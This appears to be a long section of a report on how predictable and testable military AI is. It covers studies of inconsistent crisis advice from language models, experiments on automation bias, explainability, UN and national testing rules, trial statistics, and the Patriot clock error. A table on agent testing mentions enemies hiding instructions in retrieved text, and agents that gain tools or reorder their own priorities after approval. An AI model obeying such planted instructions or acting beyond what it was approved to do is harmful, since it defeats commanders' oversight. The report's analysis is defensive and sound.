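Payne ran 21 games across seven scenarios and could repeat few matchups, so the results do not separate a model's habits from run-to-run variation. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) measured that variation by asking five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) the same question many times. The prompt described a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked the model to recommend a course of action to the US president. The researchers ran 20 simulations per model and collected 20 free-form answers in each.

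The researchers compared pairs of answers using BERTScore. In this method, a separate language model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. BERTScore matches each list with the most similar list from the other text and averages the similarities. The researchers rescaled this average and subtracted it from 1 to get an inconsistency score, which is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. The final score for a simulation is the average over all 190 pairs of its 20 answers.

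The researchers first checked the measure on texts they had altered in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, and rearranging sentences gave 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the wording as similar as possible gave 0.37. They therefore took scores of 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning. All five models' answers to the crisis varied enough to indicate such differences, and GPT-4 was the least consistent. Some pairs of recommendations had little or nothing in common. Replacing the countries' names with neutral labels did not remove the variation.

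In a second experiment, the crisis continued after an American ship misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The models' answers varied less than in the first experiment, whether China called for calm or demanded more control over Taiwan. One possible reason is that the prompt now included one of the model's earlier answers, and the researchers used the same answer in every run.

Shrivastava and colleagues asked language models the same question in different words, with the temperature set to 0, which largely removes random variation between runs. For most of the models, the answers differed more than when the researchers had repeated identical wording with random sampling on. This is the most important result for armed forces because a headquarters cannot make every officer phrase a question the same way, even though it can fix the temperature for all its users.

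Two answers can differ without either being wrong. Experienced officers might also give the president different advice, and the study had no human group for comparison. BERTScore measures how much the texts differ in meaning, not whether one plan is more dangerous. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. Still, an officer who sees only one answer cannot tell whether a small change in wording would have led the model to recommend a different course of action.

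### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A plan can also fail because the model invented a fact in it, such as a missile's range. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites results from the HalluLens benchmark, in which leading models invented answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, they made up an answer in up to 94% of cases.

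The benchmark appeared in 2025, so these results describe older models. It mainly measures how a model answers without documents to consult, and it is not a set of military questions. Giving a model checked data, as the Air Force did in DASH, is a well-established way to reduce fabricated answers.

### Whether these results apply to planning tools

The main objection to the crisis studies is that a chatbot playing a game is very different from a planning tool in service. Payne accepts that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. A planning tool can retrieve its figures from a database and limit the actions it recommends, and staff can reject the result. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for keeping the uses of AI narrow. Staff then have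 a fairly good idea of what the answer should look like and can check it.

DASH gives this objection some support because its tools worked from checked data and Ohlund's team saw no invented facts. But a planning tool that contains a language model can inherit the model's sensitivity to wording and deadlines. A database that supplies a missile's correct range cannot determine how the model will weigh defending an ally against the risk of escalation. This matters in practice because, as Kane and Chaudhry note, US forces already used Claude through Palantir's Maven platform in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

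The model inside a tool can also change. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release. The three models Payne tested behaved very differently under the same rules, so each update could change the tool's advice.

Staff review is likely to work best on the narrow, familiar tasks that Cropsey describes. In the third DASH experiment, the software's largest published advantage in quality was on unfamiliar problems, for which fewer than half of the crews' own plans were workable. Crews facing such problems might reject an absurd plan but miss a subtle error, such as an infrared weapon assigned to a target under cloud. They would also have little time to check, since saving time is a main reason for using the software.

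Payne's rates of nuclear use do not apply to a planning tool, but such a tool could still give different advice when a user rewords a question or adds a deadline. Testers could measure this by giving the complete tool each problem 20 times, varying the wording and deadline, and asking officers to judge the plans without knowing where they came from. The published DASH results do not include such a test.

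## Experiments on how operators rely on these systems

The usual safeguard for software that nobody can fully predict is to have it make recommendations and let a person decide. This helps only if the person knows which recommendations are likely to be wrong. Suppose a program labels 100 vehicles as friendly or enemy and gets 90 right. An officer who overrides ten labels at random will, on average, correct one error and introduce nine, so accuracy falls to 82%. Another officer, using the same program, knows that eight of the ten errors are among the 20 images taken at dusk. If that officer rechecks those 20 with a reliable second sensor, accuracy rises to 98%.

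People can trust a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which can lead people to act on wrong advice or to do nothing because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when the machine is known to be better.

### Aircraft identification by the public

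The largest experiment on a military task used members of the public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the advice was right, and whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

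Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. After AI advice, the predicted rate of changing was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these differences are small, and changing an answer is not an error if the advice is right. A more useful result is that, among people who did badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake instead of introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

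Participants averaged 53% in the practice rounds, where guessing would score 50%. The advice was right only about half the time, so always following it would have been no better than guessing. The experiment shows how novices respond to advice they can hardly evaluate, which may differ from how an air-defence crew uses a system it has trained on. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised the rate of changed answers by only 1.7 percentage points, which suggests that a general assurance about testing has little effect on novices.

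### Cadets, senior officers and Israeli personnel

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment, run in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The last three rows of the table cover AI advice in the easier rounds, when participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it.

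| Measure | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted rate of following AI advice when it was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 8% | 18% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain this. The cadets were also much better at identifying the aircraft, which makes wrong advice easier to reject, but they still followed it less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI. The researchers could not adjust for every difference between the groups. The public came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, while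 the cadets attended one selective academy and took it in 2025. The researchers also did not assign AI training to cadets at random, so the comparison cannot show that training made the difference.

The high figures for rejecting correct advice are hard to interpret. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, we would expect about 524 trials with AI advice, and the paper reports 516. That count therefore seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Only about half the advice was correct, so the reported 44% is also close to the highest possible value.

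Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was supposedly well tested and 4.6% of the time when it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. Relying more on a tested system is sensible, but operators who do so can be misled if the test results are wrong or come from different conditions.

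*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. Each officer read nine scenarios in which the US Army used a new AI technology in a large war, and rated their trust in it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 in the scenarios with the most civilian deaths.

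Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that military personnel defer uncritically to machines. The results show that officers care about accuracy and human control, but they never had to accept or reject a wrong recommendation in the survey. The scenarios also included the system's precision and the number of civilians killed. An officer deciding whether to approve a strike does not yet know the death toll, and may not know how accurate the system is under those conditions.

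*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an Israeli study by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, came closer to real targeting work by using a purpose-built replica of a targeting system in military use. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve strikes based on the software's information than on information from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. Shereshevsky says in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

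This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers always trust a computer more than a colleague, but it does not show that they check either one enough. In an invented example, officers approve 80% of the strikes recommended by people and 70% of those recommended by software, but only half the strikes from each source are justified. The officers are more sceptical of the software but still approve too many of its recommendations. To measure automation bias, researchers need to know which recommendations are wrong and count how many of the wrong ones people accept.

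None of these experiments tested trained crews on the system they operate in service. The participants were Israeli military personnel, war-college officers, cadets and 9,000 members of the public.

### Whether confidence figures help

A confidence figure could help people choose which outputs to check, but it can also make them check less. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) studied this in an online experiment on fact-checking, a civilian task. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in this experiment let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction.

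This policy is reasonable for fact-checking if the confidence figures are well calibrated, but riskier for target recognition. The US Air Force program that reported 90% confidence was right perhaps 25% of the time after the sensor and the viewing angle changed. Under such a policy, nobody would have checked many of the cases it got wrong. Even if people still reviewed every case, they might put less effort into those where the program reported high confidence in a wrong answer.

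### Whether explanations help people catch errors

From 2017 to 2021, DARPA ran a research programme on explainable AI, which aims to show people why a model gave a particular output. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) report that about 12,700 people took part in its user studies. Researchers guided only about 1,900 of them through the experiment, and most of the rest took part online by themselves. DARPA had planned to test the methods on the same problems but decided that a wider range of tasks would be more useful, so the results do not give a single figure for how much explanations help. Gunning and colleagues conclude that different users need different explanations and that no single method suits everyone.

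One of the studies directly measured how well radiologists could predict the answers of a program that looked for collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury, in medical images. The program explained its answers by showing similar examples it had learned from. According to slides published by the National Academies, the radiologists could predict the program's answer better than they could identify the condition. This is a success if the aim is to make the program predictable, but a doctor who can predict that the program will report a collapsed lung still cannot correct it without being able to tell whether the lung has collapsed.

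Explanations have had mixed results on practical tasks. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) found that they did not help people detect fraud or match scientific papers with reviewers. In the Israeli study, giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap in approval between software and human intelligence officers. The researchers see this as a sign that participants were less averse to algorithms and evaluated recommendations more thoughtfully. But higher approval is an improvement only if the additional strikes are justified. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept every recommendation, right or wrong, does not help them catch errors.

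Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair a system. Soldiers need to know when it will fail, not why, much as a handler can work with a dog without understanding its brain. Wood also warns that an explanation may give users a false sense that mistakes are unlikely. The claim that soldiers don't need to know why a system fails is persuasive when crews have used it for years in similar conditions, but less so in new conditions, where past experience may be a poor guide. For example, an operator who knows that a recogniser relies on the background can expect trouble in a new landscape before seeing any errors there.

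### Rule traces, probabilities and heat maps

No published experiment appears to have compared how well operators catch errors with rule-based, probabilistic and learned systems on the same military task. The ICRC considers rule-based decision support more predictable, explainable and understandable than learned systems, but this is a judgement about design, not a measurement of how people perform.

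One might expect a difference because each kind of system can show the operator different information. For the friendly fighter with the broken transponder, a rule trace would show that the program labelled it hostile because it was fast, was descending and had not replied. An operator who knew about the transponder could see at once that the third reason was worthless. A probabilistic display could show how much the missing reply raised the probability that the fighter was hostile, and what share of aircraft the program assumed to be hostile. A neural network might come with a heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output, but highlighting a tank's gun barrel does not show whether the tank is real or a decoy.

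A rule trace is an exact record of the program's reasoning, while many explanations of neural networks are approximations. But a trace of 200 interacting rules may be too long to read in the time available, and Aegis operators reportedly have trouble understanding how their own rules interact. A fair experiment would give three groups of trained operators the same tracks and labels, some of them wrong, but show each group a different kind of explanation. The researchers would count the wrong labels each group caught and the correct labels it rejected.

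### When a human check makes an unpredictable component acceptable

Many armed forces answer concerns about unpredictable AI by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The experiments support this answer only under certain conditions, most obviously that the person has enough time. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. Spending ten minutes on each of the 50 would take an officer more than eight hours a day, and ten minutes may be far too short to establish who is inside a building. Press reports, whose accuracy is disputed, describe much shorter reviews in Gaza. Patriot crews in 2003 had only moments to decide.

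The reviewer also needs information that the software did not use, or at least a different way of interpreting the same information. If netting hides a vehicle's shape from a recogniser, an officer looking at the same image may make the same mistake. A second sensor or a report from a soldier nearby gives the officer a better chance of noticing the mistake. The ICRC recommends letting users check outputs against another source. It also warns that when a system combines several analyses into one recommendation, the user may only be able to approve or reject it. An officer who sees only the final score cannot tell whether an error came from the image, the phone data or the way the program combined them.

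A reviewer who has time and other sources must still be able to recognise the error. The harder rounds of the aircraft experiment completely hid one identifying feature, so participants often could not verify the AI's advice. In those rounds, they changed their answers after AI advice 3.5 percentage points more often than in the easier rounds. People may therefore rely more on a system when they are less able to check it.

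Errors that match the reviewing officer's expectations are also hard to notice. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal scholar Anna Rosalie Greipl gives the example of a system that labels a civilian with a disability a threat because of how they walk. If the officer also finds the walk suspicious, the mistake is likely to go unnoticed. Greipl argues that more time alone is unlikely to solve this, which is plausible, since an officer who misreads the walk may still misread it after watching for longer.

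People can become worse at catching a system's errors when the system is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a program is wrong 10% of the time and its reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 2% of the final decisions are wrong. If an update halves the program's error rate to 5%, but the reviewers become less careful and catch only half the errors, 2.5% of the final decisions will be wrong. A test of the program alone would show a large improvement and miss the slight decline in the team's accuracy.

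A ministry can measure how well a crew checks a system's outputs by planting known errors in realistic work and counting how many the crew catches and how many correct outputs it rejects. If the crew catches all of 59 independent planted errors, the ministry can be 95% confident that the crew would catch at least 95% of errors like those. The result does not cover kinds of error that the testers did not think to plant, and with a learned model those may matter most.

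## Official tests: what they require and how much they can show

Planted errors test how well a crew checks a system, but someone must decide whether the system is fit for service before a crew receives it. The rules for that decision usually require reliable or predictable behaviour without setting a numerical threshold.

### What national rules demand

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must establish that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for instructions. A runtime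 monitor can enforce the limits on time and area, but testers cannot try every countermeasure an enemy might invent.

The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before fielding. It exempts some systems, including supervised ones that defend ships or bases against sudden attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. After a software change, engineers must check that the safety features still work and test any new operating state. This rule suits a state machine, because engineers can list its states. It is less clear what counts as a new operating state when engineers retrain a neural network and every parameter changes slightly.

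Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy. The law forbids weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military target. Whether a weapon that uses a learned recogniser passes this test depends largely on which vehicles the recogniser confuses with tanks, in what terrain, and how often, and lawyers rely on testers to find this out. If the tests took place only in a desert, the lawyers have no evidence of how often it makes these errors in a forest, where the army may later fight.

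British policy covers all defence AI, not just weapons. The Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, puts five ethical principles into practice, including reliability. Systems must perform as expected within acceptable limits, and their owners must keep testing them as they learn or move into new settings. Unlike a single test before purchase, this continued testing directly addresses distribution shift.

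### The UN text on predictability

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires. It says states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for example by learning during the mission. If a weapon is later modified in a way that significantly affects how it selects and attacks targets, states should review the modification. The draft does not use the words "predictable" or "reliable".

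The campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked for the return of wording on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, because people need these properties to understand a weapon's effects. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July 2026 draft included all four, along with a duty to test in realistic and variable environments. The ICRC saw this wording as a way to put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

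Delegates were still arguing over wording in the group's final week. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, Australia's delegate acknowledged that "predictable" and "explainable" mattered to a number of delegations, but said it was difficult to use terms with separate technical meanings. The delegate also wanted to restore the word "realistic" in a passage on testing by simulation.

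Australia's concern about the terms is reasonable. If a text required predictability without defining it, each state could choose the easier meaning (a known failure rate) over the harder one (individual attacks that can be foreseen). But defining the word would solve this better than dropping it.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and their chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week. In the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he says the report's risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls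 for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

States also disagree about what the adopted text obliges them to do. Turkey, which like the United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, stated for the record before the adoption that the text creates no new legal obligations. In another United Nations transcript, its delegate says that each state will conduct legal reviews under its own existing duties.

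The report's definition creates a further problem for reviewers because it covers any set of weapons and other technology that can jointly find, choose and lethally attack a target without the operator stepping in. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that in a network one sensor may find the target today and another tomorrow, so reviewers may be unable to determine in advance which combination forms the weapon. States might then have to review radars and analysis programs merely because they could feed into an attack. Testers have the same difficulty, since a network of ten sensors, five analysis programs and four weapons can form 200 different chains of one sensor, one program and one weapon, and a trial of one chain is only indirect evidence about the other 199.

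The convention's review conference in November 2026 gave none of this legal force. The campaign group counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement, but the convention works by consensus. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that, on the last night, "elaborate" replaced "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was dropped from the draft after reported Russian objections. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and states will decide whether it should be binding only when the drafting is finished. The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Until states decide, the only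 binding demands for predictability come from existing law and each country's own rules.

### How many trials are enough

Let p be the chance that a system fails in a single trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, testers can work out how large p could be before such a clean run became implausible. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is the value of p that satisfies:

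(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n when that limit is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 such trials, testers can be 95% confident only that the system fails less than about 3% of the time.

| Success rate to show, at 95% confidence | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
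|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A system that meets the requirement can easily fail such a test. One that succeeds 99.5% of the time fails half as often as a 99% requirement allows, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would have to fail only about once in 2,800 trials. Testers can allow a failure or two, but then they need more trials.

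Live trials on this scale are rare. At a hypothetical price of $1 million each, 299 missile firings would cost $299 million. The learned agents in the X-62A made only 21 test flights. Testers therefore rely heavily on simulation, where thousands of runs cost little, but the results are then established only for the simulator. Some of the drone trackers in the Cambridge study did far worse in live flights than in simulation, and more simulated runs would not have revealed the difference. The argument in Geneva over the word "realistic" concerned the same weakness.

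### Why a result covers only the conditions tested

Suppose testers try a recogniser by day and at night, in clear air and fog, over three kinds of terrain, and with and without camouflage. That makes 24 combinations, so if they divide 299 trials evenly, each combination gets about 12. If every trial succeeds, the testers have shown 99% success for this mix of conditions, but for any one combination they have shown only that the failure rate is below 22%. Showing 99% success separately for all 24 would take 7,176 trials.

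The overall figure can also be correct and still mislead. Suppose the recogniser works perfectly in 23 of the combinations but fails 20% of the time in the last, camouflaged vehicles in a foggy forest at night. Its average failure rate over the whole mix is 0.8%, so the claim of 99% success is true. There is a 7% chance that all 12 trials in the bad combination succeed and the testers notice nothing. If the army then fights mostly in those conditions, the recogniser will fail nearly 20% of the time. The enemy can cause this deliberately by moving only in such conditions.

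How much a test can show also depends on whether its trials are independent. If a team flies 30 trials a day for ten days, and weather is the main cause of failure, it has 300 flights but only ten samples of weather. Ten days without a failure are compatible with failures on up to 26% of days. Repeated passes over the same parked vehicles have a similar problem.

### What a software update does to the result

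Strictly speaking, the 299 trials are evidence about only one version of the software. If the software is rule-based, engineers can sometimes prove that the tested property still holds after a change. A retrained neural network may fail on inputs that the old version handled correctly, even if it does better on average.

Engineers do not always have to start testing from scratch when a recogniser is updated. If they run the old and new versions on 10,000 recorded images and get the same labels every time, they can be 95% confident that the versions differ on fewer than 0.03% of images like those. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two differ. If earlier tests showed with 95% confidence that the old version's failure rate was below 1%, engineers can therefore be at least 90% confident that the new version's is below 1.03%. The comparison takes a few hours of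 computing and no live trials.

There would have been little reason for the update if the old and new versions never differed, and where they do differ, someone has to establish which label is right. The method also works much less well for a program that acts. A recogniser's labels don't change the recorded images it is tested on, but a drone's movements change what it sees next. If the new version turns right where the old one turned left, the recording doesn't contain what the new version would have seen.

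### What published trials have found

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reports to Congress every year, but since its report for 2021 it has kept some findings in a restricted edition. Many trials of AI-enabled systems are never reported publicly. Much of what outsiders know about failed trials therefore comes from journalists.

Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents with uncrewed boats in US Navy trials. In a July trial off California involving boats from two rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea, one boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, the other maker's boat hit its side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A person familiar with the events attributed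 both accidents to a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon's innovation unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with one supplier, L3Harris. Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment, while an L3Harris manager defended the safety and capability of its product without discussing the accident.

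In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal described failures in tests of systems from Anduril, which makes the YFQ-44A and the Lattice software. More than a dozen drone boats had failed in a navy test off California in May, and sailors had warned of a risk to life. That summer, a mechanical fault damaged the engine of the company's uncrewed jet in a ground test, and in August a test of its Anvil counter-drone system started a fire that burned 22 acres in Oregon. Anduril replied that it was making progress, and that such setbacks are normal in weapons development and did not reveal fundamental flaws in its technology.

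Anduril's reply is plausible but incomplete. Developers run trials to find faults, and a programme that never reports one may be testing too gently. The engine and fire incidents also have little to do with how predictable AI software is. To judge whether the setbacks are normal, a buyer needs to know how many trials each version went through and whether failures are becoming rarer. Neither the company's reply nor the press reports give these figures, so a buyer can tell that these failures happen but not how often.

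The boat accidents reported by Reuters show more about the kind of failure. A boat and its autonomy software can each work in separate tests and still fail when connected. The calculations above would not reveal this unless the trials used the complete system.

### Testing language-model agents

In June 2026, the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a project in which language-model agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask how much confidence existing test methods could justify in such a system.

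Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 distinct test practices, each detailed enough to show what testers examine, when, and against what criterion. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system under test, and arrived at eight assumptions. They conclude that language-model agents weaken all eight.

| What established tests assume | How language-model agents weaken it |
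|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | An agent combines actions in ways nobody listed, and similar-looking actions can have very different effects |
| Testers know the inputs when they design the test | The agent chooses which sources to query, and a retrieved text may contain hidden instructions from an enemy |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | The agent can gain tools, databases and sub-agents after approval |
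| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Each step builds on the one before, so small differences grow, and memory can carry over between runs |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Stored memory changes the agent's behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its own priorities as the situation changes |
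| Parts that work alone will work together | Agents pass each other free text, and plans that are valid separately can conflict |
| A person can supervise the system | Delegation and speed leave the operator less time and a less accurate idea of what the system is doing |

They illustrate the first assumption with a system that proposes two transfers of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit that screens the main attacking force, an hour before the attack. A tester who groups actions by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might test only the first. People who write rules by hand face this problem too, but they can at least read the rules to see which transfers are permitted.

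Memory causes the most direct conflict with the statistics of testing. An agent that keeps a picture of the sea for a naval group passes its earlier inferences to the next watch along with real observations, and the relieving officer cannot tell them apart. If testers run the agent 299 times without clearing its memory, the last trial tests a different system from the first. If they wipe the memory before each trial, the trials are closer to independent, but the result describes an agent that no ship would use. Freezing the memory in service would keep the test result valid but remove the ability the navy wanted.

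The sixth assumption is that testers can recognize a failure. An agent that moves fuel from one brigade to another may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and the output is the same in both cases. A tester who records only the output cannot tell whether the decision was right, and so cannot count failures or put a bound on the failure rate.

None of this is evidence that agents fail often. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments and acknowledge that they mostly inferred the strain on each assumption from the properties of agents and the descriptions of test methods. They relied on public documents and about a dozen interviews with people they knew, so they may have missed solutions that classified programmes already have. They did not assess whether the eighth assumption, on supervision, can be repaired, because that requires studies of operators.

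Some of the assumptions also fail in systems without a language model, as when Aegis crews add rules, called doctrine statements, after the factory's tests. The two cases differ in degree and in how visible the change is. An officer writes a new doctrine statement and can reread it, whereas a change in an agent's memory may have no author and may leave the declared configuration unchanged.

The review concludes that testers can still support narrow claims if the methods for them mature. The documented methods might support the claim that an agent never issues an order through a given channel, because software blocks it, or that its plans for a defined type of supply problem vary between runs by no more than a measured amount. They cannot justify the broader claim that the agent "supports planning reliably". Richard and colleagues would also do part of the testing during service, through staged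 fielding, continuous monitoring and approvals that expire under stated conditions, such as when the supplier changes the model or the unit moves to a new region.

### A smaller test office and a 30-day target

The United States now has fewer people to test systems in service. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He called some of its functions redundant, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, objected that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes adequately. Trials continue because the army, navy and air force still have their own test organisations, but these belong to the services that want the equipment.

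The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 increased the pressure for speed. It set a target of adopting new frontier models within 30 days of their release, created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and named testing and certification among the possible obstacles to speed. The board cannot waive operational testing of major weapons before full production, because federal law requires it. No comparable law requires testing when a planning tool receives a new language model. Directive 3000.09 is also department policy rather than statute, although it has its own waiver procedure.

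If a new model arrives every 30 days, a team would need to run ten independent trials a day without a failure to show 99% success before the next model arrives. To show 99.9%, it would need about 100 a day. A computer can easily run that many staff problems, but officers would have to judge the answers, and the trials would still cover only the problems that someone had thought to include.

The strategy's case for speed is that moving too slowly is riskier than fielding imperfect models. This is a serious argument, because the older version that stays in service while testers examine the new one also makes mistakes. An enemy who repaints vehicles every few months can make a carefully tested recogniser obsolete before it enters service. Testers also need far fewer trials to find out which of two versions is better than to show that either is highly reliable. If the old version mislabels 20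 of 200 images and the new one mislabels eight, four of which the old one also got wrong, a difference this large would arise only about 1% of the time between equally accurate versions. A team with labelled images could make this comparison in a day.

That argument is strongest for a tool already in use whose errors do little harm and are easy to notice, such as a program that summarises reports. It is much weaker for a new weapon, which has no predecessor for comparison and whose failures may kill people before anyone counts them. Crews also learn by experience where a system goes wrong, and each new model makes part of that knowledge out of date, a problem that a test of the software alone would miss. If a unit keeps the label "tested" on a system after its model has changed, its officers may rely on the label, as the West Point cadets did, and trust the new version because of how the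 old one performed.

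## Air defence in combat: records and accident inquiries

Combat can expose faults that testers never thought to look for. The longest record of such faults comes from air defence, because armed forces have used automated rules and tracking programs against aircraft and missiles for decades. Official inquiries have reconstructed several of the resulting failures in detail.

### The clock error at Dhahran

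On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the air base there never fired at the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

When a Patriot radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The radar processes only the echoes from a small area, called the range gate, around that position. If the object appears there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system filters out the missile.

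The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, a tenth is 0.000110011001100..., which repeats forever, as a third does in decimal (0.333...). The computer could store only 24 binary digits, which made each tenth of a second about 0.0000000954 seconds too short. After 100 hours it had counted 3.6 million tenths, so its calculated time was about 0.343 seconds short (3,600,000 × 0.0000000954). The table gives GAO's figures for how the error grew.

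| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 48 | 0.1648 seconds | 330 metres |
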